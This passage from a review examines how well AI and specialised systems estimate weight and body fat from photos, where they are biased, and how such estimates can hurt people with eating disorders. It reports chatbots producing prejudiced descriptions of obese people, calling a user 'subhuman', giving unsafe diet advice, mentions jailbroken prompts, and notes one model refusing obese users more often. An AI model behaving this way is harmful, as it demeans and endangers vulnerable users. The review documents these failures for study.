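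Another method was considerably less accurate. *Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape* describes a system that builds a 3D body from four phone photos and estimates body fat from its shape. In a test on 119 people, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 5.5 points, compared with about 2.7 for the Amazon system on the same measure. For 95% of people, the error was between about 9 points in one direction and 12.5 in the other.

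The researchers also gave their system silhouettes from the DXA scans of the same 119 people, which removes most of the problems with clothing, pose and cameras, but the typical error only fell to 4.3 points. Even a nearly perfect outline leaves much of the uncertainty, because people with the same shape can have different amounts of muscle and fat. *Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application* makes a similar point about people of normal weight who carry a lot of fat, sometimes called "skinny fat".

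A model built with little data can still have a fairly low average error. *Multimodal AI for Body Fat Estimation* (ALDajani, 2025) used only 282 photos of men from Reddit and got an average error of 3.3 percentage points. The estimates varied more for very lean and very fat men. The men reported their own body fat, and fewer than half of the figures reportedly came from a DXA scan, so the network may have partly learned how men on Reddit guess their own body fat.

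How accurate an estimate appears also depends on the scanner it is compared with. Ramirez, Bustami and colleagues (2026), in *Reference method matters*, compared estimates from a 3D imaging app with several DXA systems and software versions, and found that the agreement varied. A network trained on data from one type of DXA machine may also learn that machine's errors, and a test on the same type won't reveal them. Majmudar and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study.

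### How well people guess

These errors are hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do. Barrington and Farid compared their mannequin system with human experts and members of the public. They were interested in police work, where such mistakes can be serious. In one case, an expert measured a robber in surveillance video at 6 feet 1 inch (185 cm), and George Powell, who is 6 feet 3 inches (191 cm), was sentenced to 28 years in prison. Two later experts put the robber at under 5 feet 10 inches (178 cm). A court vacated the conviction in 2018, partly because of these inconsistencies.

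The researchers weighed and measured 58 people on the Berkeley campus. They photographed each person 15 times in a studio, once with a stool for reference, and five times in a narrow corridor with a ceiling camera. Ten certified experts in measuring things from photos each judged five corridor photos, knowing the width of a door and one distance in the corridor. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, 236 members of the public gave usable answers without any measurements to help them. About 22 of them judged each photo.

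The AI system estimated weight no more accurately than the experts or a typical member of the public, and the experts did no better than the public. The experts judged only a few dozen photos in total, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but certification clearly didn't give them a large advantage.

The most accurate weight estimates came from taking the median, or middle, of the public's guesses for each photo. Suppose someone weighs 70 kg and five people guess 58, 66, 71, 75 and 84 kg. The typical guesser is 5 kg off, but the middle guess is only 1 kg off, because guesses that are too high balance guesses that are too low. The public's median guesses were more accurate than the AI system's estimates, even though the system had the average distance between people's pupils to set the scale.

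Barrington and Farid also tested guessing the average American height and weight for each person's sex, without using the photo. This worked well for height, with a median error of 4.2 cm, and neither the AI system nor the experts did better. But it was the least accurate method for weight, with a median error of 17.5 kg.

That last comparison makes the other methods look better than they are. The participants were mostly students and weighed about 20% less than the average American, so the national average was a bad guess for nearly all of them. Assuming the weights followed a bell curve, guessing the study's average weight for each person's sex would have given a median error of about 8 kg, which is much harder to beat than 17.5 kg.

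### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on photos of people

No published study appears to have tested ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini by giving them photos of a few hundred people, asking for each person's weight or body fat, and comparing the answers with a scale or a DXA scan. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) provides this kind of test for household objects. Its 10,813 questions, such as how tall a microwave is, each have a measured answer.

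The evidence for people is a few anecdotes. The man from Art of Manliness got a body fat estimate within half a percentage point of his scan. Dhru Purohit reports in *Quick FREE Hack to Optimize Body Composition*, published in his newsletter Try This, that ChatGPT's estimate was within 2.4 points of his DXA scan. He adds that a strength coach, Anna Riedl, found errors of about 2.4 points for men and 5 to 7 for women, but he doesn't explain how she tested it.

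Like the first man, Purohit supplied his weight, so neither story shows how accurate an estimate from a photo alone would be. People are also more likely to write about an estimate that was impressively close than about one that was 8 points off. These stories make it plausible that an assistant can sometimes estimate a man's body fat fairly well, but they don't show how often it fails.

The closest thing to a proper test on bodies is a medical study from August 2026, *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*. The researchers showed 153 photos of burns to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and asked what share of the area in the picture was burned. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 percentage points of a careful tracing of the burn. The models were correct in 32.5% to 70.2% of cases.

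All three also gave answers that were too close together. When the true burned share rose by 10 percentage points, their estimates rose by only 5.8 to 7.6 points. Specialised estimators show the same shrinkage towards the average. This gives some reason to suspect that assistants' estimates of body weight shrink too, although a burn is a patch on the skin, and the share of the body it covers doesn't depend on how far away the person stood.

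### What food and objects can tell us

Researchers have tested assistants much more thoroughly on the weight of food than on the weight of people. For *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (2025), Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues weighed meals and took 52 photos of them next to a knife and fork. In September 2024 they gave the photos to three models that are now old.

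| Model | MAPE for food weight | Rise in the estimate when the food weighs 100 g more |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 36.3% | 67 g |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.3% | 70 g |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.0% | 56 g |

The last column shows shrinkage again. In one extreme case, ChatGPT estimated 255 g for a lentil curry that weighed 480 g. While writing their prompt, the researchers found that with only brief instructions, the models gave typical serving sizes and couldn't tell small portions from large ones. The models did better when told to compare the food with other objects in the picture. Someone who just asks "how much do I weigh?" may similarly be getting a typical body weight.

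An assistant can misjudge amounts in photos but still rank them well. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, ChatGPT-4 underestimated the weight of medium and large meals but was good at ranking 114 meals by nutritional content. If this holds for bodies, an assistant may be better at judging which of two people is heavier than at estimating either person's weight.

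Extra information also helps. Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-5 on 195 dishes in *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*. It estimated calories better when it also had details that a photo can't show, such as the type of fat, and better still with a full list of ingredients and amounts. Removing the photo but keeping the list made the estimates worse, so the model was using both. For body weight, the equivalent would be giving the person's height and perhaps their weight last year.

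Results for objects are somewhat better. Yokomizo and colleagues' test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in the previous section, used about 300 objects with a median weight of only 80 g. Gemini scored 0.721, the score it would get if every estimate were either 28% too low or 39% too high. It had about 15 frames from a video that went all the way round the object, far more than a single selfie provides. Assistants still did better than an older method that reconstructs the object in 3D, which favours simply asking an assistant.

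These tests only partly apply to people, whose weight should be easier to estimate in some ways. Adults differ less in density than household objects do, and less in weight than portions of food do. Going by the American averages that Barrington and Farid use, guessing 79 kg for every woman would give an average error of about 16 kg, or 20% of the average weight. An error of 36% on people would therefore be worse than guessing the same weight for everyone without looking at the photo, and it would be surprising if a current assistant did that badly.

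In other ways, people are harder to estimate from photos than food is. Loose clothes can hide a person's shape, and most selfies don't include objects of standard size, such as a plate and cutlery, to show scale. Companies also train their assistants to be polite, which might lower the estimates for heavy people, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The food studies also tested older models, and newer ones may be much better. But newer models still give typical values when a picture doesn't determine the answer. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and two other models on 131 clips of a hand-held gripper touching objects, asking for the peak force in each. None estimated it reliably. GPT-6 Astra was best at ranking the clips by force but overestimated almost every one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered zero for 77 of them. Force is harder to see than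 weight, so these results are little guide to the size of the errors for bodies. But they suggest that a recent model's plausible estimate may depend less on the photo than it seems to.

### Does the same photo get the same answer?

No published study seems to have measured how much a model's body weight estimates vary when it is given the same photo repeatedly. In the burn study, the researchers gave each model every photo five times with the same prompt. The highest and lowest estimates for a photo typically differed by 5 percentage points for the most consistent model and 25 for the least consistent. A user of the least consistent model could be told that a quarter of the area was burned, then ask again and be told it was half.

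Averaging the five answers reduced the average error by only 0.24 to 2.22 percentage points. Barrington and Farid found a benefit from combining the estimates of a crowd, whose members make different mistakes that partly cancel out. A single model tends to repeat the same mistake, and averaging removes only the random part of its error. Asking an assistant for a weight estimate ten times and taking the middle answer is therefore unlikely to be much more accurate than asking once.

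Specialised estimators are more consistent. Majmudar and colleagues measured each participant twice, and the two photo estimates nearly always agreed to within about 1.6 points of body fat. But consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. The most consistent device in the study, a home device, usually gave two readings within about 0.2 points of each other, yet it had the largest average error of any method tested, at 5.9 points.

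## Are the estimates worse or more prejudiced for some groups?

Photo estimates can be unfair to a group if they are less accurate for its members or come with prejudiced comments about them, such as that a fat person looks lazy. A model could estimate everyone's BMI correctly and still produce such comments. Researchers have found modest differences in accuracy by sex and race in specialised estimators, and clear prejudice against fat people in vision-language models, although those tested are now old.

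### Body fat errors by sex, race and BMI

Majmudar and colleagues broke down the errors of Amazon's body fat system by group. *Beyond BMI* (Zhou, Charton and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Google's PhotoScan, using people whose data was not used to train it. The table gives the average error in percentage points of body fat, with the number of people in brackets.

| Group | Amazon's system | Google's PhotoScan |
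|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.88 (52) | 1.83 (45) |
| Women | 2.34 (82) | 2.38 (95) |
| White | 2.00 (81) | 2.21 (52) |
| Black | 2.72 (32) | 2.85 (11) |
| Asian | – | 2.16 (57) |
| Hispanic | – | 2.02 (12) |

Both systems had an average error about half a point larger for women than for men. But women also have more body fat, and their errors were slightly smaller as a share of the true value, at 6.1% compared with 6.8% for men in the Amazon study. Women's errors were also smaller by this measure in the Google study, so it is hard to say that either system is worse for women.

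The gap between Black and white participants is harder to dismiss, because in the Amazon study it remains when errors are expressed as percentages (7.9% for Black participants and 6.0% for white participants). The Google study had only 11 Black participants, so its result could easily be chance. But the two companies' systems showed similar gaps, 0.7 and 0.6 points, so the difference is probably real. Errors were about a third larger for Black participants than for white participants.

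In the Amazon study, the average error was largest for people with a BMI below 25. It was 2.5 points for them, 1.9 for people with BMIs from 25 to 30, and 2.2 for people with higher BMIs. Most of the errors in the lowest-BMI group went in the same direction, since they still averaged 2.2 points when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to cancel out.

Farina, Orlandi and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Single-Image Smartphone Assessment of Total Body Fat and Abdominal Fat*, found that the error changed significantly with body fat in women but not in men. Majmudar and colleagues put this effect at about one point for the leanest and fattest women and consider it too small to matter in practice.

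Results from other apps are mixed. *Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application* found that the app it tested disagreed significantly with other methods for women but not for men. The app also gave higher estimates of fat mass than an air displacement chamber for participants from racial and ethnic minorities, but not for other participants. The paper warns against concluding that race itself caused the difference. *Evaluation of automated anthropometrics produced by smartphone-based machine learning* found that apps that measure the body from photos made similar errors on Black and white people's waists, but much larger errors on Black people's hips than on white people's.

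### BMI from faces

Siddiqui, Rattani and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of Bias of Facial Analysis based BMI Prediction Models*, tested whether balanced training data would make errors equal across groups. They trained five neural networks on 2,400 photos each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with equal numbers in the normal, overweight and obese categories. The networks' average errors still differed across these groups.

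| | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weight | 3.19 | 3.07 | 3.51 | 2.60 |
| Overweight | 3.24 | 2.69 | 3.42 | 2.97 |
| Obese | 4.85 | 4.81 | 6.39 | 5.65 |
| All | 3.77 | 3.53 | 4.44 | 3.74 |

Black men had the smallest overall error, which is unusual because many other face-analysis systems do worst with dark-skinned people. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this result to face shape. Relative to its height, the face was 19.6% wider in obese Black men than in other Black men, but only 6.4% wider in obese white women than in other white women. If weight shows less in white women's faces, a network has less information for estimating it.

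But the source of the photos may explain part of the gap. Most came from MORPH-II, a collection of mugshot-style pictures taken in controlled lighting. To balance the data, the researchers needed about 1,130 photos of obese people from each group. MORPH-II had more than enough for Black men, but only 665 for Black women, 484 for white men and 169 for white women, so at least 41%, 57% and 85% of these groups' photos, respectively, must have come from other collections. The errors for obese people rise in the same order. The networks may have been less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of photos as well as on white women's faces.

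The networks estimated BMI with slightly less error for overweight Black women than for overweight white women, but they put 31% of the Black women in the right weight category, compared with 42% of the white women.

### Who is in the training photos

In *Digital Scale*, 49% of participants identified as female, 9% identified as male, and 42% gave no gender. The developers warn that this imbalance may affect accuracy, but they do not report errors separately for men and women.

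Other collections have different gaps. About 77% of the 55,352 pictures in MORPH-II show Black people, while only 160 show Asian people and 57 show Indian people. Siddiqui and colleagues describe three other widely used collections of faces as mostly white. In one of them, a set of celebrity photos, the women's average BMI is 20.9 and the men's is 25.2. A network trained on it could learn to guess a low BMI for any woman when her face shows little about her weight.

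Google trained PhotoScan on 35,323 people with an average age of 64 from UK Biobank, a British health study. It also used a second group of 677 people with a wider range of ages and ethnicities, about 13% of them African American. The second group was much more varied than most samples, but the error was still larger for Black participants, though that result is based on very few people.

### How a small group gets the majority's answer

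Estimates shrink towards the average of the training data, and that average mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose 90% of the people in a training set are dieters with an average BMI of 32, and 10% are runners with an average of 22. The overall average is 31. If the network can't tell the two groups apart and its R² is 0.6, the formula from the section on how photos reveal weight gives:

typical runner: 31 + 0.6 × (22 − 31) = 25.6

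typical dieter: 31 + 0.6 × (32 − 31) = 31.6

The runner's estimate is 3.6 points too high, enough to move them from healthy weight to overweight. The dieter's is only 0.4 points too low. Because there are nine dieters for every runner, the errors average to zero, and the developers would find the problem only by checking the runners separately.

More photos of runners would help if the network could learn to recognise runners, because it could then shrink their estimates towards 22 instead of 31. But some differences between people don't show in a photo, and for those, more data can only shift the error from some people to others.

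In a group of 100 people with the same outline, 98 might have 25% body fat and two very muscular people might have 15%. A network that can't tell them apart minimizes its squared error by estimating 24.8% for everyone. That is 0.2 points off for most people and 9.8 points off for the muscular ones. If the developers added muscular people to the training set until it was half muscular, the best estimate would become 20%, which is 5 points off for everyone. The two groups would then have equal errors, but the average error in the original population would rise from 0.4 points to 5.

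When muscle is visible, the network can learn to use it, but doing so barely reduces its average error while muscular people are rare. Telling the two muscular people apart from the other 98 would reduce the average squared error by only about 2, compared with 25 if they made up half the group. More varied training data would therefore fix some of the unequal error, especially for groups that look different in photos but are rare in training sets.

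### People missing from the tests

Researchers often leave out the people most likely to get a bad estimate. Majmudar and colleagues accepted only adults aged 21 to 80 who weighed less than 400 pounds (181 kg). They excluded people with amputations, prosthetic limbs or breast implants, among others. Women who could be pregnant took a pregnancy test first, presumably because the DXA scan uses X-rays. That precaution makes it difficult to test body fat estimates on pregnant women, and a system trained without images of them may classify a pregnant belly as fat.

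The standard BMI ranges don't fit people who have lost a limb, even if the weight estimate is right. For example, someone who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 70 kg has a BMI of 22.9. If they have lost a leg that would have weighed 12 kg, their BMI would be 26.8 with the leg. Software that fits a two-legged mannequin to the photo could also add the missing leg's weight to its estimate.

Underweight adults are missing from the studies too. The lowest BMI in the Amazon study was 18.5, just inside the healthy range, and Siddiqui and colleagues had no underweight category. The low average errors in the body fat studies therefore don't apply to someone with a dangerously low weight.

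Few of the studies include children. None of the studies that report results by sex or race report them separately by age or for very muscular people. *Digital Scale* kept only photos of people standing upright, which excludes most wheelchair users. The Amazon study included nine Asian people, four Hispanic people and one American Indian, too few to draw conclusions about any of these groups.

For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, every group is still untested.

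### The same BMI doesn't mean the same thing for everyone

An assistant could estimate BMI equally well for all groups and still mislead some about their health. The men and women in the Amazon study had almost the same average BMI (30.0 and 29.5), but the men had 28.6% body fat and the women 39.4%.

Asian BMI cut-offs, such as the Indian threshold of 23 for overweight, are lower because of differences between populations. Someone 1.65 m tall who weighs 65 kg has a BMI of 23.9. An assistant using the standard ranges would tell them their weight is healthy, while a doctor following the Indian guidance would call them overweight. The assistant has to know the user's ancestry to choose the right cut-off, and it would do better to ask than to guess from their face.

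BMI may also be a weaker indicator of disease risk for some people. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a measure of insulin resistance, a condition in which the body responds weakly to insulin and which can lead to diabetes. The correlation was 0.58 in women and 0.35 in men, so BMI accounted for about a third of the variation in women and an eighth in men. With only 64 measurements from men, some of that difference could be chance. The ratio of belly fat to hip fat differed less between the sexes, with correlations of 0.46 in women and 0.55 in men. More training photos wouldn't fix this problem, because it comes from choosing to estimate BMI.

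### What models say about fat people

Prejudice can appear even when nobody asks about weight. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that testers showed an artificial picture of a woman to an early version of GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, and asked it to advise her. The model focused on her body weight and on body positivity, the idea that people should accept their bodies whatever their size. The advice may have been kind in tone, but the testers hadn't raised the subject of her body. OpenAI then made the model refuse such requests. A single example can't show how common the behaviour was.

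Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of behaviour on a much larger scale in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*. They used 171,000 artificial pictures of people at work, arranged in sets where the person changes but the job and background stay nearly the same. One type of set shows a man and a woman, each in five versions: skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed. If a model describes the obese doctor differently from the skinny one, the person's appearance is the likely reason.

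The researchers showed the pictures to five open models, which anyone can download, and collected over 57 million answers. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a smaller sample. In one prompt, they asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics. An automated tool scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be offensive, and the researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each set.

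The average gaps were fairly small. But in the worst tenth of the sets that varied body type, age and tattoos, the gap in the keyword answers was at least 0.30 to 0.42 for the open models, depending on the model, and at least 0.18 for GPT-4o. In the worst tenth of the sets that varied race and gender, it was at least 0.19 to 0.30 for the open models and at least 0.13 for GPT-4o. Among the body-type sets with the largest gaps, a picture of an obese person drew the most offensive answer 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 20% if appearance made no difference, since two of the ten pictures in each set show an obese person.

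Some of this gap may come from accurate descriptions, because the tool may count "fat" as offensive even when the person in the picture is fat. The words about character are stronger evidence of prejudice, because a picture can't show those traits. For obese Latino people, the words that models used unusually often included "lazy", "incompetent", "rude" and "selfish". Models also used the fewest words associated with competence for pictures of obese people and old people.

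When the researchers asked the models to rate people's job performance from 1 to 10, most groups got similar scores, but obese men and women got lower ones. The models also tended to rate obese people as less competent, less warm and likely to make a worse first impression in a job interview.

The image generator may have caused some of these differences by adding stereotypes to the pictures, such as a sloppier shirt or a duller expression for an obese person. Howard and colleagues repeated part of the study with real photos and found similar racial patterns, but those photos weren't labelled by body size. Nobody seems to have checked the results for obese people with real photos.

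Newer tests haven't filled this gap. *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used 700 real photos and varied race, gender and occupation, but not body size. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer multiple-choice questions about people's income, education, politics and religion. When asked to describe the photos, they still used different words for different groups. If body size works the same way, a model that refuses to comment on someone's weight might still write about them less favourably in another task, such as drafting a profile from their photo.

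### Where the prejudice comes from

Training on more photos of fat people, labelled with accurate weights, would probably do little to correct this fault. Howard and colleagues also tested the language models underlying the five vision-language models, replacing each picture with a short description such as "an obese doctor". The text-only answers tended to be most uneven in the same cases as the answers to pictures, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.77. Much of the prejudice therefore seems to come from text, although learning to handle images made it worse in most of the models.

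Telling a model to be fair works only sometimes. The researchers tried five instructions, one of which was not to judge people by traits such as race, age or body type. The most effective instruction roughly halved the worst gaps for one model, from 0.39 to 0.18, and reduced them similarly for two others. It barely changed the fourth model and made the fifth somewhat worse.

Blocking offensive answers can create another inequality. GPT-4o refused the keyword request for 4% to 6% of the pictures of obese people, about five times as often as for the other groups. Howard and colleagues suggest that a filter may have been blocking offensive answers. Such a filter would protect fat users from insults, but the assistant would also refuse them more often than thin users who asked the same question.

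## What harm can an estimate do to a vulnerable user?

An estimate can harm a vulnerable user whether or not it is accurate, because asking for it can be part of the illness. Clinicians have described how this happens, and some of their patients already send photos to chatbots. But nobody seems to have run a trial that gave people photo estimates and followed them afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from therapists' accounts, tests of diet advice and experiments with scales.

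### Checking over and over

People who body check may pinch their waist, try on the same jeans every morning or weigh themselves several times a day, usually because they fear they have gained weight. A good result calms them for a while and a bad one makes them more anxious. Either result keeps their attention on their body, so they soon check again. In *An experimental analysis of body checking* (2007), Shafran, Lee and colleagues had some women scrutinise their bodies in a mirror. The women felt less satisfied with their bodies straight afterwards, but only briefly.

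For *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks of generative AI for people with eating disorders. One of them recalled that when therapy moved to video during the pandemic, patients were often preoccupied with how they looked on screen. Someone who wants a photo estimate has to photograph their body and choose a picture to send, so they have checked their appearance before the assistant answers.

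An assistant can give different weight estimates for the same photo, and a new pose or different lighting can change the number further. A bathroom scale gives nearly the same reading each time, so users have little reason to try again. If an assistant's estimates for one person vary with a standard deviation of 3 kg, and that person asks five times and believes the highest answer, they will on average believe a figure 3.5 kg above the assistant's typical one. A person who wants a low answer has a reason to keep asking until they get it.

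### Why a flattering answer can harm too

People with body dysmorphic disorder often ask their family whether they look all right. Emily Hemendinger, the therapist interviewed by Hastings, explains that they then discount the answer because it came from their mother, and that relatives eventually lose patience. A chatbot will keep answering. In *How is AI impacting those with BDD?*, the charity BDD Foundation's summary of a Rolling Stone article, Melbourne psychologist Toni Pikoos says her clients can also take a chatbot's opinion as objective because it has nothing to gain, although it may only be repeating their own worries back to them.

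A harsh answer confirms what the person feared, and Hemendinger expects it to deepen their depression and their preoccupation with the flaw.

Telling a user "you look slim" can strengthen their compulsion to ask, even when the answer is true and well meant. The relief it brings rewards them for asking, so the next time they feel doubt, they are more likely to ask again than to let the feeling pass. Hemendinger expects that people will have to use the chatbot more and more to get the effect they want.

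Praise can also reward unhealthy thinness. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, helped build a chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and then praised whatever they said. Her team discovered that some users had named how visible their bones were, and it redesigned the exchange. An assistant that congratulates someone on a low body fat percentage could make the same mistake, and it would be less likely to notice because it would have only a photo.

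### A number to aim for

Another of the experts says that people with anorexia may treat general information about diet or exercise as rules. Cheri Levinson, who treats and studies eating disorders, adds that her patients tend to think in black and white, which makes it hard for them to question advice that sounds authoritative. Winecoff and Klyman therefore list even correct information about "healthy" weight, BMI and body fat as a possible risk. They also warn that people with eating disorders may not read a disclaimer as intended. Someone given a range of 68 to 84 kg may remember only the higher number.

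Patients also tend to lower their goal weight as they approach it. A photo estimate is a particularly bad target because it shrinks towards the average, as described earlier. In that example, with an average BMI of 27 and an R² of 0.6, a user aiming for an estimated BMI of 20, which is well within the healthy range, would typically get that estimate only when their true BMI had fallen to about 15, which is dangerously low. Someone who trusted the estimates more than the scale could become seriously ill while aiming for a number that looks sensible.

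### Comparing one photo with another

Many people photograph themselves every week to see whether a diet is working. If they have an AI assistant estimate their weight from each photo, random errors will look like gains and losses. If the estimates again vary with a standard deviation of 3 kg, a person whose weight never changes will see an increase of 2 kg or more in about one week out of three. A vulnerable user can take a false increase as a reason to eat less and a false decrease as evidence that eating less has worked.

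Users can also compare themselves with other people. Winecoff and Klyman list replies that rank or rate users as a risk, because people with eating disorders often compare themselves unfavourably with others. Clinicians told them that they sometimes avoid offering group therapy, especially to adolescents, because patients may compete over who is the sickest. A more accurate assistant wouldn't prevent this harm. The food studies suggest that assistants may be better at ranking bodies than at estimating their weight, so the answer to "which of us is thinner?" could well be right.

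### When an underweight person gets a normal figure

Shrinkage can also make a dangerously thin person's estimate look normal, as in the earlier example where a BMI of 17 came out as 21. If their family has been urging them to see a doctor, they can now point to the estimate as a seemingly neutral opinion that nothing is wrong. People with eating disorders often go untreated for years, as Winecoff and Klyman note, and many don't recognise that they are ill. This harm follows from the way estimators err, but there don't seem to be any documented cases yet.

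The same number could instead frighten someone who overestimates their size, as thinner women tended to do in the study with adjustable figures.

Even a correct estimate can be falsely reassuring, because a person can be seriously ill at a normal or high weight. In atypical anorexia, someone restricts food severely and may lose a lot of weight without becoming underweight. Sharon Maxwell, an activist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that she went undiagnosed for 19 years and almost died. She blames the kind of advice that encourages larger people to lose weight. An assistant that correctly told someone in her position that they were overweight might encourage them to keep restricting food.

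### What patients and other users report

Pikoos says AI comes up in almost every session with her clients who have body dysmorphic disorder, many of whom ask it to rate their attractiveness or suggest cosmetic improvements. In *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?* (Behounek, 2026), Hemendinger describes people who upload a picture and ask AI to rate them "really harshly". She links this to looksmaxxing communities, where boys and men have their faces analysed, compared and ridiculed.

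Some chatbots have given vulnerable users what they asked for. One that called a man "subhuman" also recommended invasive surgery costing tens of thousands of dollars, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI removes incredibly grim, previously recommended chatbot suggesting invasive surgeries*.

These accounts show that the behaviour exists among patients, but they can't show how common it is or whether it made anyone worse. Therapists see people who are already ill, and a person with body dysmorphic disorder who stopped using AI might go back to checking mirrors. Most of the accounts are also about attractiveness, and few mention an estimate of weight or body fat.

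Other people say a critique helped them. Kayla Drew, one of the women in Al-Sibai's article, asked ChatGPT about her skin, hair, clothes and makeup, and spent about $200 on what it suggested. When she asked about whitening her teeth, it reminded her to look after her dental hygiene. She liked this because nobody else would have said it, and she felt she needed to hear it.

It would be patronising to assume that Drew was wrong about her own experience. But people who seek reassurance compulsively also feel better at first, so satisfaction soon after a reply isn't good evidence that the reply was harmless. To test for harm, a researcher would have to question the same people again some weeks later and find out how often they had gone back to the chatbot since.

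### What chatbots say about eating and weight

Researchers have tested chatbots' replies about food and weight much more carefully. These tests used text without photos, so they show how an assistant might handle the conversation around an estimate, but not the effect of the estimate itself.

In the highest-profile test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 180 prompts to six AI tools in 2023. Psychiatric Times (2025) cites its finding that 32% to 41% of replies were harmful. The 32% is for image generators, while the 41% is the overall rate and includes 60 prompts that used "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a chatbot's safety rules. The three text chatbots gave harmful replies to 23% of the ordinary prompts and 67% of the jailbroken ones. The 23% is the relevant figure for someone who simply types a question, but those prompts were also written to draw out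 harmful content, and the models are now old.

In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (2025), Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues looked at more ordinary conversations. They invented ten adolescents aged 10 or 15 and wrote a script for each, with help from people who had experienced eating disorders. Some were only curious about weight or dieting, and others were upset about their weight or looks. Two were underweight, wanted to lose weight quickly and didn't want their parents to know. The researchers ran each script once on ChatGPT 3.5 and once on Claude Instant, between December 2023 and January 2024.

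The replies were friendly and mostly discouraged drastic measures, and almost all suggested talking to a trusted adult or a professional. But the chatbots didn't ask follow-up questions, and they never directed anyone to a specific regulated service such as the NHS, even when a character seemed to be planning to restrict food. They also presented ordinary advice about sleep or water as a way to manage weight. They answered questions about appearance better than questions about weight, saying more about how bodies differ and less about changing them.

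The study covers only 20 conversations, too few to estimate a rate of harmful replies, and both models are long out of date. But it shows that a warm tone is a poor sign that a reply is safe. Social Care Today's *We can't stop teens asking ChatGPT about weight and body image* (2026) describes a more recent informal test, in which an adult posed as a 14-year-old girl who wanted to lose a lot of weight very fast. The chatbot's first reply was supportive and included a yellow heart.

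In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested how much the user's situation matters. They built 11,712 prompts by joining a sentence about the user to a request, either of which could be neutral or risky. For example, a user who wanted to eat well or one who said they had anorexia might ask for an ordinary suggestion or a severely restrictive plan. In other prompts, the user claimed to be asking for a friend or to have a specialist's approval.

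Up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. None of the three models consistently refused when any advice would be unsafe. Nearly all the replies that complied used dieting language, such as talk of calories or restriction, even when the request was neutral. The models were small and available for anyone to download, so the percentages probably don't apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The clinician who reviewed a sample of 268 replies also co-wrote the paper, and another clinician might have judged some replies differently.

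In the newest test, reported in *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum to three newer open models. They sent each question alone and then with 16 short user profiles, which varied the person's race, gender and BMI. Most profiles also hinted at an eating disorder or stated it outright. Another model, Claude, graded every reply as low, medium or high risk for each of the seven kinds of harm that Winecoff and Klyman had identified. A reply graded low risk on all seven scored 100%.

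The models gave high-risk replies about twice as often when they saw only the question. The questions contained plenty of clues, including slang from pro-anorexia communities, but the models didn't reliably act on them. Profiles that mentioned an eating disorder raised the scores by 10 to 14 points. The models refused outright only 0.04% of the time.

Body size made the largest difference among the personal characteristics.

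| Model | Average safety score with a profile | How much safer the replies were for low-BMI profiles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 82.8% | about 15 points |
| Gemma 4 | 79.5% | about 15 points |
| Qwen 3.6 | 67.7% | about 25 points |

A 15-point gap is roughly equal to two of the seven kinds of harm each moving up one risk level. Some of the gap may be justified, because the profiles gave both a current and a goal BMI, and advice to eat less is more dangerous for someone who is already thin. But all the questions came from an eating disorder forum, so the larger users also needed careful answers. Women got safer replies than men, and white users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, though these gaps were mostly below 5 points.

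The true scores are probably a little lower. A clinician also graded some of the replies, and Claude was more lenient than the clinician on 18% of them and stricter on 7%.

If assistants react to bodies in photos as these models reacted to a stated BMI, a photo could make the reply less safe for a larger person with an eating disorder, or for an underweight person whose body the assistant misjudges as average. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

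### When people with eating disorders use a chatbot

All of these tests judge replies by their possible effects on a reader. *Private Yet Social* (Choi and Kim, 2024) describes a study closer to real use, in which 26 people with eating disorders spent ten days using WellnessBot, a chatbot the researchers built. According to Winecoff and Klyman's summary, participants valued having somewhere to talk without being judged and trusted the chatbot highly, but it sometimes drew their attention to weight or supported their dieting. Psychiatric Times reports that none of them questioned its mistakes. If patients trust a wrong estimate as readily, adding "this is only a rough guess" may do little to protect them.

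In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its support chatbot, Tessa, after users found it giving weight-loss advice (Michigan Public, 2023). The association said its technology provider had replaced Tessa's prewritten answers with generative AI without telling it.

A survey suggests that people will talk to a chatbot about their bodies even when it follows a fixed script. Sharp (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, surveyed 230 users of one such chatbot and found average satisfaction ratings of 76 in Australia and 79 in Canada. The users chose whether to answer and there was no comparison group, so the survey can't show that JEM prevents eating disorders.

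### Does seeing a number cause harm?

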